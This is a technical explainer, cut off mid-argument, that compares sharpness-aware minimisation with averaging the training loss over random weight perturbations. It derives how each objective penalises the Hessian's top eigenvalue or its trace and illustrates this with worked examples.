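# Averaging the loss over random weight perturbations, compared with worst-case sharpness-aware training

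## Flat minima, weight perturbations and sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and random weight perturbation (RWP) both train a neural network so that its training loss stays low at weights near its final ones. SAM aims to minimise the worst-case objective, which is the highest training loss at any weights within a fixed distance of the current ones. RWP aims to minimise the averaged objective, which is the expected training loss after adding random noise, usually Gaussian, to the weights. Both methods use approximations that are easier to compute, and a result about an approximation may not hold for the exact objective.

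### Loss, gradients and curvature

A network turns an input into an output by means of a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Write $w$ for the list and $d$ for its length. For each of $n$ training examples a loss $\ell_i(w)$ measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer, and the training loss is the mean:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ collects the derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights, over and over. Computing it on all the data at every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates it on a minibatch $B$, a random sample of typically 32 to 512 examples:

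$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L_B(w),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each such gradient takes one backpropagation, a pass backwards through the network that yields all the derivatives at once, and the number of backpropagations per step is the usual measure of a method's cost.

Networks that fit their training data equally well can differ in accuracy on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It reached 99% accuracy on the training images and 63% on unseen test images. The difference between performance on training data and on unseen data is the generalisation gap. The same network, trained to the same training accuracy with much larger minibatches, scored only 58% on the test images. One possible explanation for the lower score is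 that the loss has a different shape around each solution.

The Hessian $H$, the $d \times d$ matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the local shape of the loss. At a minimum, where the gradient is zero, a small step $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 \epsilon^\top H \epsilon$. The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The top eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

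With two weights, the loss $L = \tfrac12(10w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ is an elongated bowl with its minimum at the origin. Its Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, so the top eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, is 10, and the trace, which is the total curvature, is 11. A step of length 0.1 from the origin raises the loss by 0.05 along $w_1$ but only 0.005 along $w_2$. The round bowl $\tfrac12(6w_1^2 + 6w_2^2)$ has a top eigenvalue of 6 and a trace of 12, so it is flatter than the elongated bowl by the first measure but sharper by the second. The choice of measure matters here because, to leading order at a minimum, the worst-case objective penalises the top eigenvalue, while the averaged objective penalises the trace.

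### The flat-minimum hypothesis

The idea that flat solutions generalise better goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994). Their later journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997), defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error is nearly constant. Using description length, they argued that weights in a flat region can be rounded to a few digits without spoiling the fit, whereas weights at a sharp minimum need many. The flat solution therefore takes fewer bits to describe, which makes it simpler, and simpler models tend to overfit less. Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* had already connected this kind of simplicity to noise by showing that adding Gaussian noise to a weight limits how much information it can hold.

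Keskar and colleagues revived the hypothesis that flat minima generalise better, this time for modern networks. They trained six networks with minibatches of 256 examples and with minibatches of a tenth of the training set, and measured sharpness by searching a small box around each solution for the highest loss. On the deep CIFAR-10 network, sharpness was about 9 for small batches and 925 for large ones. The sharp solutions were steep in few directions, perhaps 5% of the space, and fairly flat in the rest. They suggested that the noisy gradients from small minibatches push the weights out of narrow valleys.

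That is a correlation, and batch size changes more than sharpness. Keskar and colleagues had also noted in passing that small-batch training ends farther from its starting point, and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) took up this difference. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments traced the gap in test accuracy to the smaller number of updates in large-batch runs, and closed it by adjusting that number. The original evidence therefore doesn't show whether sharpness caused the poorer test accuracy or only accompanied it.

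Broader surveys of trained networks give the hypothesis moderate support. Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022), in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, trained 2,916 variants of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and tested how well ten sharpness measures ranked them by generalisation gap. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the training loss averaged over Gaussian weight noise scored 0.61, the trace of the Hessian 0.54 and its top eigenvalue 0.42. Among networks that differed only in width, however, the averaged loss scored −0.76, meaning that sharper networks tended to have a smaller gap. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, show that even for two-layer networks, flatness provably implies generalisation only in some settings. In other settings,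 some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and algorithms that seek flatness sometimes fail and sometimes still find solutions that generalise well.

### The SAM update

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the hypothesis into a training method. Their objective is a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon),$$

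plus an ordinary penalty on large weights. The perturbation radius $\rho$ is the length of the whole perturbation vector; 0.05 proved a sound default. Sharpness, in this setting, is the amount by which the inner maximum exceeds $L(w)$.

Finding the exact maximum over millions of dimensions is out of the question, so SAM approximates. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, $L(w+\epsilon) \approx L(w) + \epsilon^\top \nabla L(w)$, and among all vectors of length at most $\rho$ the one that raises a linear function most points straight along its gradient:

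$$\hat\epsilon(w) = \rho\, \frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|_2}.$$

It remains to differentiate $L(w + \hat\epsilon(w))$. Since $\hat\epsilon$ itself changes when $w$ changes, the chain rule yields two terms: the gradient at the uphill point, and that same gradient multiplied by the derivative of $\hat\epsilon$, which involves the Hessian. Foret and colleagues drop the second term to save computation. What is left is the SAM update,

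$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L_B\big(w + \hat\epsilon(w)\big),$$

with $\hat\epsilon$ computed on the same minibatch.

In the elongated bowl above, suppose the weights are $(0.3,\, 4)$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The gradient there is $(3, 4)$, of length 5, so the uphill step is $(0.3, 0.4)$ and leads to $(0.6, 4.4)$, where the gradient is $(6, 4.4)$. SAM then returns to $(0.3, 4)$ and descends using $(6, 4.4)$, which lies closer to the steep direction than the gradient $(3, 4)$ that SGD would use.

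In an appendix, Foret and colleagues trained a small WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without the dropped term. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training but diverged near convergence. The version without the term reached a lower test error, which they could not explain. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, warn against the common reading that SAM's update lowers the maximum loss over the neighbourhood. SAM computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another, which does not guarantee a lower maximum. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove that the kind of sharpness SAM reduces depends on the batch size.

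With SAM, Foret and colleagues cut the test error of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, from 20.3% to 18.4%. The solutions were also flatter. In one CIFAR-10 network, the top Hessian eigenvalue at convergence was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. SAM needs a second backpropagation at every step, which cannot begin until the first has finished, so training takes about twice as long. To keep the CIFAR comparisons fair, Foret and colleagues allowed the runs without SAM twice as many passes over the data.

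### The random update

RWP replaces the uphill step with a random one. In its plain form, as Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, set it out, each training step draws fresh noise and takes a single gradient at the perturbed weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L_B(w + \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

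Drawing the noise adds almost no compute to a step of SGD. The noise scale $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, whereas SAM's $\rho$ limits the length of the whole perturbation. The noise vector has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With ten million weights and $\sigma = 0.01$, that is roughly 32, several hundred times SAM's default $\rho$.

Because the noise does not depend on $w$, the plain RWP update is noisy but follows the gradient of the averaged objective on average, whereas SAM's update omits a term from the gradient of its objective. In the bowl example, starting from $(0.3, 4)$, the perturbation $(-0.4, 0.3)$ gives the gradient $(-1, 4.3)$ and its mirror image $(0.4, -0.3)$ gives $(7, 3.7)$. Their mean is the ordinary gradient, $(3, 4)$, because the bowl's curvature is the same everywhere, and averaging can change the average update only where curvature varies.

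Weight noise is much older than SAM. In the early 1990s Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalization and Learning Trajectory*, expanded the training error in powers of the noise and found that the noise adds two penalty terms. One contains the squared sensitivity of each output to each weight, and the other contains the output's second derivative multiplied by its current error. Both terms are also multiplied by the square of the weight, because the noise was proportional to the weight. In experiments, An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, found that weight noise improved generalisation only on the classification problem.

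### Rescaling, and noise that follows the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised an objection that applies to both objectives. Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, z)$. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by $\alpha > 0$ and dividing those of the next by $\alpha$ therefore changes the sharpness but not the function the network computes, so the training and test error stay the same.

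The smallest example has two weights, $a$ before the ReLU and $b$ after it, and must map the input 1 to the output 1. For positive weights the loss is $\tfrac12(ab - 1)^2$, so every pair with $ab = 1$ has zero loss, and all these pairs compute the same function. At each of them, one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, because moving along the curve $ab = 1$ does not change the loss, and the other is $a^2 + b^2$. This second eigenvalue is 2 at $(1, 1)$, 9.1 at $(3, \tfrac13)$ and about 10,000 at $(100, 0.01)$. The highest loss within a distance of $\tfrac13$ is 0.14 around $(1, 1)$ and at least 0.5 around $(3, \tfrac13)$. The averaged loss also differs between these two points, since small noise of scale $\sigma$ raises the expected loss by about $\sigma^2$ at the first and $4.6\sigma^2$ at the second.

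Dinh and colleagues prove the general result that, for any minimum of a ReLU network with a non-zero Hessian, another minimum computes the same function but has a Hessian with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue and trace. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's measure, the volume of the flat region, can't distinguish between minima either, because it is infinite at every one. The problem also occurs in networks with no non-linearity. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) shows that a solution of such a network becomes arbitrarily sharp if one of its weight matrices is small enough.

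Dinh and colleagues grant that the flat minima found by ordinary training do tend to generalise better, but they argue that a sharpness value means little until one fixes how the weights encode the function. For example, penalising raw sharpness during training pulls the tiny network from $(3, \tfrac13)$ towards $(1, 1)$ without changing its predictions.

The usual remedy is to scale the perturbation to the weights. In image networks the natural unit is the filter, the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer. Bisla and colleagues point out that filters in the same network can differ widely in norm, so equal noise on every weight overwhelms a small filter and barely affects a large one. Li and colleagues give each weight in filter $j$ noise with standard deviation $\sigma\|w^{(j)}\|$. Multiplying a filter by 3 then triples its noise, so the perturbed network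 behaves as before. Bisla and colleagues print the covariance with the norms unsquared, which taken literally would make the noise grow only by $\sqrt3$ and only partly cancel the rescaling. They report that filter-scaled noise gave better final results than equal noise. Filter scaling does make RWP less exact, because the noise now depends on the weights and the update ignores that dependence, much as SAM's ignores the derivative of $\hat\epsilon$.

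Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, did the same for the worst case. Their adaptive sharpness takes the maximum over perturbations with $\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho$, where $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix that holds either the absolute value of each weight or the norm of its filter. In the two-weight network the search region is a circle of radius $\rho$ at $(1, 1)$ and an ellipse with half-axes $3\rho$ and $\rho/3$ at $(3, \tfrac13)$. Every point of the ellipse has a partner in the circle with the same product $ab$, so the two maxima agree, and Kwon and colleagues prove that this holds for every rescaling that $T_w$ tracks. The first-order uphill step becomes

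$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\, \frac{T_w^2 \nabla L(w)}{\|T_w \nabla L(w)\|_2},$$

which moves large weights further than small ones. The rest of the SAM update stays as it was.

Kwon and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness tracks the generalisation gap much more closely than ordinary sharpness does, with a rank correlation of 0.64 against 0.17 across networks that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout. Its advantage as a training target is smaller. In the CIFAR-100 runs of Bisla and colleagues, adaptive SAM had a lower error than SAM on a 16-layer WideResNet under all three data-augmentation schemes, by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. On two other architectures, which method had the lower error varied, and the gap never exceeded 0.4 points.

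## What the average and the maximum each penalise

For small perturbations, each objective equals the ordinary training loss plus a penalty with a simple formula. The two penalties depend on different features of the Hessian, and they differ greatly in size in a network with millions of weights.

### Exact definitions

The averaged objective with Gaussian noise is

$$L^{\mathrm{avg}}_\sigma(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(w+\epsilon)\big].$$

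Theoretical work often fixes the length of the noise instead. Wen and colleagues, in their analysis of SAM, draw a Gaussian vector $g$ and rescale it to length $\rho$, so that the perturbed weights fall uniformly on a sphere around the original ones:

$$L^{\mathrm{sph}}_\rho(w) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\left[L\left(w+\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right)\right].$$

The worst-case objective is the inner maximum that SAM approximates:

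$$L^{\max}_\rho(w) = \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

The average loss over a sphere cannot exceed the maximum loss over the ball of the same radius, because the ball contains the sphere. The average under Gaussian noise can exceed that maximum, since a Gaussian vector can have any length.

These definitions use the loss on the whole training set. Computing each objective on minibatches and taking the mean changes the maximum but not the averaged objective, because averages over noise and data can be taken in either order. Suppose there are two training examples, each its own minibatch, with losses $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$. Within distance $\rho$ of the origin, each loss reaches $\rho^2$, so the mean of the two maxima is $\rho^2$, but the mean loss, $\tfrac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, reaches only $\tfrac12\rho^2$. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko,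 Croce and colleagues, 2023) defines worst-case sharpness as the mean of minibatch maxima, which is closer to what SAM computes.

### The penalty from averaging

A Taylor expansion gives the loss at slightly perturbed weights:

$$L(w+\epsilon) \approx L(w) + \epsilon^\top \nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\, \epsilon^\top H \epsilon.$$

Now take the mean over Gaussian noise. The linear term vanishes, because every perturbation is as likely as its mirror image. The quadratic term is the sum of $\tfrac12 H_{ij}\,\epsilon_i\epsilon_j$ over all pairs of weights. The noise on different weights is independent, so $\epsilon_i\epsilon_j$ has mean zero when $i \ne j$ and mean $\sigma^2$ when $i = j$. Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains, and its sum is the trace:

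$$L^{\mathrm{avg}}_\sigma(w) = L(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(w) + O(\sigma^4).$$

The cubic term vanishes by the same symmetry as the linear term. On the sphere, the squared components of the noise sum to $\rho^2$, so each has mean $\rho^2/d$ and the penalty becomes $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$.

This derivation does not require $w$ to be a minimum. At any $w$, the penalty measures total curvature and does not depend on the size of the gradient. Negative eigenvalues offset positive ones, so a saddle point with curvatures of 100 and −100 incurs no penalty.

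For a quadratic loss the formula is exact. The Hessian of the elongated bowl $\tfrac12(10w_1^2+w_2^2)$ has trace 11 at every point, so averaging raises the loss by $5.5\sigma^2$ everywhere without changing the bowl's shape or the location of its minimum. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) also derives that smoothing does not change the curvature of a quadratic.

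The approximation $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is good on at least some real networks. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, fine-tuned pretrained models in three settings, added Gaussian noise to the final weights, and averaged the rise in loss over 100 draws. The approximation matched that average to within 3%. They had to use a different range of noise scales for each architecture because the weights differ in scale.

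### The penalty from the maximum

At a minimum the gradient is zero and only the quadratic term matters. Write a unit vector $v$ in terms of the Hessian's eigenvectors, with coefficients $c_i$ whose squares sum to 1. Then $v^\top H v = \sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$ is a weighted mean of the eigenvalues. It is largest when all the weight falls on the top eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, which gives

$$L^{\max}_\rho(w) = L(w) + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_1(H) + O(\rho^3) \quad \text{at a minimum.}$$

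Elsewhere the linear term no longer cancels, because the maximum can pick the uphill direction and ignore its mirror image. For small $\rho$ the worst perturbation points almost exactly along the gradient, so that

$$L^{\max}_\rho(w) = L(w) + \rho\,\|\nabla L(w)\|_2 + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\frac{\nabla L^\top H\, \nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_2^2} + O(\rho^3).$$

The fraction is the curvature along the gradient, which equals $\lambda_1$ only if the gradient lies in the most sharply curved direction.

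In the elongated bowl with $\rho = 0.5$, the worst-case rise at the minimum is 1.25. At $(0.3, 4)$, where the gradient has length 5, the gradient term contributes 2.5 and the curvature along the gradient adds 0.53. Their sum, 3.03, is slightly below the true worst-case rise of 3.27 because a radius of 0.5 is not small here. The average rise over the sphere is 0.69 at both points.

The gradient term exceeds the top-eigenvalue term when the gradient norm is greater than $\rho\lambda_1/2$. This threshold is 0.6 for SAM's default radius of 0.05 and a top eigenvalue of 24, the value Foret and colleagues measured in a network trained without SAM. Theoretical work therefore often studies the simpler objective $L(w) + \rho\|\nabla L(w)\|_2$, whose gradient matches SAM's update to first order in $\rho$ (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025, *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability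 of SAM*). The penalty in this objective still brings curvature into the update, because its derivative is $\rho H$ times the unit vector along the gradient.

The worst-case objective therefore penalises mostly the gradient early in training and mostly the top eigenvalue later. This shift also complicates measurements of sharpness. In one comparison of CIFAR-10 networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only those with at most 1% training error, so that the gradient term would not outweigh the curvature.

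Both penalties are small near a minimum. With $\rho = 0.05$ and $\lambda_1 = 24$, the worst-case penalty is 0.03. Wen and colleagues prove that a preference for flat minima appears only when the optimiser brings the objective to within order $\rho^2$ of its lowest value. If the error is larger, any minimum of the training loss is close enough. They illustrate the preference with a toy loss $p\,y^2 + q\,z^2$, where $y$ and $z$ are two of four weights and the coefficients $p > q > 0$ depend on the other two. The loss is zero wherever $y = z = 0$. Among these minima, the worst-case objective with a small radius is lowest where $p$ is smallest, and the averaged objective is lowest where $p + q$ is smallest.

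When the perturbation is scaled to the weights, the average still penalises a trace and the worst case still penalises a top eigenvalue at a minimum of the loss, but the matrix now has entries $w_i H_{ij} w_j$. If the noise on weight $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma|w_i|$, the averaged penalty becomes $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2 H_{ii}$. In the two-weight network with $ab = 1$, the trace and top eigenvalue are both 2 for every choice of $a$ and $b$, so rescaling the layers no longer affects either penalty.

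### Why random noise needs a larger radius

The squared length of a Gaussian perturbation is the sum of $d$ independent terms with mean $\sigma^2$, so it has mean $\sigma^2 d$ and standard deviation $\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}$. For large $d$, this standard deviation is a tiny fraction of the mean, so the length stays close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, with a spread of about $0.7\sigma$ however many weights there are. With a million weights and $\sigma = 0.01$, nearly every draw has a length within 0.02 of 10. Gaussian noise in many dimensions is therefore almost the same as noise on a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt d$.

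To compare the objectives at equal radius, set $\sigma = \rho/\sqrt d$. At a minimum the two penalties are then

$$\text{average: } \frac{\rho^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,H}{d}, \qquad\qquad \text{maximum: } \frac{\rho^2}{2}\cdot\lambda_1.$$

The average penalises the mean eigenvalue of the Hessian, while the maximum penalises the largest. With $d$ weights, a random direction has on average only $1/d$ of its squared length along any given eigenvector, so it barely moves the weights in the few directions where the loss curves most sharply.

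Suppose a network has $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ weights, and its Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 100 and 999,990 of 0.01. The worst perturbation of length $\rho = 0.1$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 0.1^2 \times 100 = 0.5$. The trace is about 11,000, so the mean eigenvalue is 0.011, and a random perturbation of the same length raises the loss by about 0.000055 on average. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each weight raises the loss by $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2} \times 11{,}000$ on average, so raising it by 0.5 requires $\sigma \approx 0.0095$. Noise of that size has a length of about 9.5, which is 95 times $\rho$.

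In general, random perturbations need a radius $\sqrt{d\lambda_1/\mathrm{tr}\,H}$ times as large for their average rise in loss to match the worst-case rise. This ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are equal and $\sqrt d$ if only one is non-zero.

Enlarging the noise makes the two penalties equal in size, but they still respond differently to changes in curvature. In the million-weight example, the nearly flat directions supply 91% of the trace because there are so many of them. Lowering the ten sharp eigenvalues from 100 to 1 would reduce the worst-case penalty by 99% but the averaged penalty by only 9%.

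Li and colleagues measured a similar ratio in a ResNet-18 trained with SGD on CIFAR-10. They perturbed its weights at a range of radii and recorded the mean training loss over minibatches of 256 images. Random noise reached the same loss as SAM's uphill step only at a radius roughly 100 times as large. They scaled the noise to each filter, so the formula above does not apply exactly. They also used SAM's single uphill step instead of the true maximiser, which would reach any given loss at the same radius or a smaller one. The ratio for the exact worst-case objective would therefore be at least as large.

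The perturbation sizes used in training show the same disparity. *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2022) compared SAM, at radii between 0.01 and 0.5, with RWP on CIFAR-100, in a network whose initial weight vector had length 80. The useful random perturbations were orders of magnitude longer than SAM's, and much smaller random ones gave far worse results. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) reports that replacing SAM's uphill direction with a random one also lowers accuracy.

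The contrast between typical and worst directions is even greater in large language models. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the same distances along random directions and along the worst direction that gradient ascent could find. Along random directions, benchmark scores stayed almost constant over a wide range before collapsing. For one model, they established with 99% confidence that noise of scale 0.01, which amounts to a vector of length over 800, left the safety score intact in over 90% of directions. Along the worst direction, every capability had collapsed by the shortest distance they plotted. The scores stay flat and then drop suddenly because they count answers only as right or wrong. When the researchers measured likelihoods instead, the landscape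 was smooth.

### Minima that the two objectives rank oppositely

Two minima of a network with 100 weights can have the same training loss but different Hessian eigenvalues. At minimum A, for example, one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 99 are zero. At minimum B, all 100 eigenvalues are 2.

| | Trace | Top eigenvalue | Averaged penalty, $\sigma = 0.01$ | Worst-case penalty, $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
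| A | 100 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| B | 200 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The radii match, since $0.01 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The averaged objective is lower at A and the worst-case objective is lower at B. At B every perturbation of length 0.1 raises the loss by exactly 0.01. At A the rise depends on how much of the perturbation lies along the one steep direction. It is smaller than at B for about five random directions in six, but 50 times as large in the worst case.

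The averaged objective makes sense if the perturbations that matter have no preferred direction, as with independent errors in storing each weight. The worst-case objective makes sense if they tend to line up with the steep direction, or if a single bad perturbation would be unacceptable. For generalisation, the relevant change is the shift from the training loss surface to the loss surface on new data, and neither objective contains any information about the direction of that shift. Averaging amounts to assuming that all directions are equally likely, while the worst-case objective protects against the most damaging one.

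Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in which the right choice of sharpness measure depends on the data. Their model is a diagonal linear network, which predicts with a linear function of its inputs but stores each coefficient as a product of two weights, $\beta_i = u_i v_i$. With suitably scaled perturbations and uncorrelated inputs, average sharpness at a minimum equals the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest $|\beta_i|$. The coefficients $(3,0,0,0)$ therefore have a sharpness of 3 by both measures, while $(1,1,1,1)$ has an average sharpness of 4 and a worst-case sharpness of 1. If only a few inputs matter, the solution with the lower average sharpness is likely to generalise better, but worst-case sharpness is the better predictor of generalisation if all of them matter about equally.

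Another experiment used 200 such networks, trained on a problem where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The scaled trace ranked the solutions by test loss fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The top eigenvalue could rank them in the opposite order to the trace.

The two measures also disagree on larger networks. Li and colleagues found that their ResNet-18 models trained with plain RWP looked flatter along random directions than those trained with SAM, yet had much larger top eigenvalues. The RWP models also generalised worse, but Li and colleagues suspect that the heavy noise had kept them from converging properly, so the result does not settle which measure is better.

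### Where the expansion fails

The Hessian at a point describes the loss only very close to that point. Consider two one-dimensional wells of the form $-D\,e^{-x^2/2s^2}$, where $D$ is the depth and $s$ the width. One has depth 1 and width 0.1, and the other has depth 0.01 and width 0.01. Both have curvature $D/s^2 = 100$ at the bottom, so no measure based on that curvature can distinguish them. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ does distinguish them, because it multiplies the depth at the centre by $s/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the wide well keeps 89% of its depth and the narrow one keeps 20%.

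In many dimensions, noise much smaller than a well's width can erase the well. Averaging multiplies the depth of a round well in $d$ dimensions by $(1+\sigma^2/s^2)^{-d/2}$. With 1,000 dimensions and noise a tenth as large as the well's width, less than 1% of the depth remains, because the typical perturbation has length $\sigma\sqrt d \approx 3.2s$ and lands outside the well. The second-order formula predicts that the loss rises by five times the well's depth, but it cannot rise by more than the depth itself.

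*An Alternative View* (2018) uses this effect to explain why SGD might avoid sharp minima. If SGD's gradient noise acts like averaging over nearby weights, it smooths the loss, which removes narrow minima and leaves wide ones.

Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, found structure of this kind in trained image networks. Near the minimum, the loss along the gradient direction grew more slowly than a quadratic. Over a larger region, the landscape of a VGG11 network on CIFAR-10 was a small, sharp well inside a wide, flat one. This does not contradict the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' trace formula, because they tested it on different networks and at their own noise scales, but the formula may not hold at larger scales.

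One remedy is to measure the loss at the perturbation scale of interest. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) replaces the trace with the mean rise in loss under Gaussian perturbations, divided by $\sigma^2$. It replaces the top eigenvalue with the largest rise that gradient ascent finds from a set of trial directions. Both measures agree with the Hessian values, up to constant factors, as the perturbations shrink.

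Large noise can also move a minimum to a place where the original loss is high. The function $(\theta^2-1)^2$ has two minima, at $-1$ and $1$, with a local maximum at 0. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* shows that averaging moves the minima to $\pm\sqrt{1-3\sigma^2}$. Once $\sigma$ reaches about 0.58, they merge into a single minimum at 0, where the original loss has its local maximum. By contrast, the worst-case objective with a radius of 0.6 still has two minima, at $\pm 0.8$, because the maximum loss over any interval that includes 0 is at least 1.

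## Why SAM's update is not the worst-case objective

SAM approximates the maximum with one uphill step, ignores how that step changes with the weights, and works on minibatches. We therefore have to analyse the update itself to learn which kind of sharpness it reduces. Wen and colleagues did this for the two extreme batch sizes. When each batch is the full training set, SAM reduces the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, as the worst-case objective does. When each batch is a single example, it reduces the trace, which the averaged objective penalises.

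### Three kinds of sharpness

Wen and colleagues compare the worst-case loss and the average loss over a sphere with a third, the ascent-direction loss $L(w+\hat\epsilon(w))$, which is the loss at the end of SAM's uphill step. As the radius shrinks, the worst-case loss favours minimisers of the training loss whose Hessian has the lowest top eigenvalue, and the average favours those with the lowest trace, as the expansions above imply. The ascent-direction loss favours those whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue is lowest, even though it is meant to approximate the worst-case loss.

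The elongated bowl $\tfrac12(10w_1^2+w_2^2)$ shows why SAM's update differs from the worst-case objective. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so it gives no uphill direction. If the weights are slightly off the minimum along $w_1$, the uphill step follows $w_1$, the steep direction. If they are off along $w_2$, the step follows $w_2$ and raises the loss only about a tenth as much. An optimiser that minimised the ascent-direction loss exactly would approach the minimum along $w_2$, where that loss depends only on the smallest curvature.

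SAM avoids this outcome because it drops the term for how the uphill step changes with the weights. Each of SAM's two approximations is misleading on its own, but with full-batch gradients, together they happen to favour the same minimisers as the worst-case objective.

### Full batches: the top eigenvalue

Full-batch SAM first behaves like ordinary gradient descent and comes close to a set of minimisers. It then drifts slowly along that set towards points where the Hessian's top eigenvalue is smaller. This drift depends on the gradient aligning with the direction of highest curvature.

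In the elongated bowl, with the learning rate and radius both 0.05 and the weights at $(\tfrac1{60}, 0)$, the uphill step leads to $(\tfrac1{15}, 0)$, where the gradient has length $\tfrac23$. The update then moves the weights by $\tfrac1{30}$, to $(-\tfrac1{60}, 0)$, and the next update brings them back, so SAM keeps oscillating across the valley in the steep direction. A small displacement along $w_2$ shrinks by about 6.5% per step, so the gradient comes to point almost exactly along $w_1$. Wen and colleagues prove that this happens from almost every starting point in any quadratic bowl with a single steepest direction, provided the learning rate is below $1/\lambda_1$. They also prove that the gradient aligns with the steepest direction for general losses near the valley floor.

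The drift comes from the gradient at the uphill point. Write $u$ for the unit vector along the gradient. Then

$$\nabla L(w+\rho u) \approx \nabla L(w) + \rho H u + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\nabla\big(u^\top H u\big),$$

where the last derivative holds $u$ fixed. The first two terms act across the valley and, to leading order, have no component along the floor. Once $u$ lines up with the top eigenvector, $u^\top H u$ equals $\lambda_1$, and each update moves the weights along the floor by about $-\tfrac{\eta\rho^2}{2}\nabla\lambda_1$. Bouncing reverses the sign of $u$ but leaves $u^\top H u$ unchanged, so these small movements add up. The process takes on the order of $1/(\eta\rho^2)$ steps.

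### Single examples: the trace

With one example per batch, the alignment needs no time to develop. Let $f_k(w)$ be the network's output on example $k$, a single number, and let $\ell$ be the loss as a function of that output. The chain rule gives the Hessian of that example's loss:

$$H_k = \ell''\,\nabla f_k \nabla f_k^\top + \ell'\,\nabla^2 f_k.$$

The argument then has four steps.

1. At a perfect fit the loss is at its lowest possible value, so $\ell' = 0$ and the second term vanishes.
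2. The remaining matrix has rank one, with a single non-zero eigenvalue, $\ell''\|\nabla f_k\|^2$. That number is both its top eigenvalue and its trace.
3. The gradient of the example's loss is $\ell'\,\nabla f_k$, which already points along the matching eigenvector. A SAM step on example $k$ therefore reduces $\lambda_1(H_k)$, which equals $\mathrm{tr}\,H_k$.
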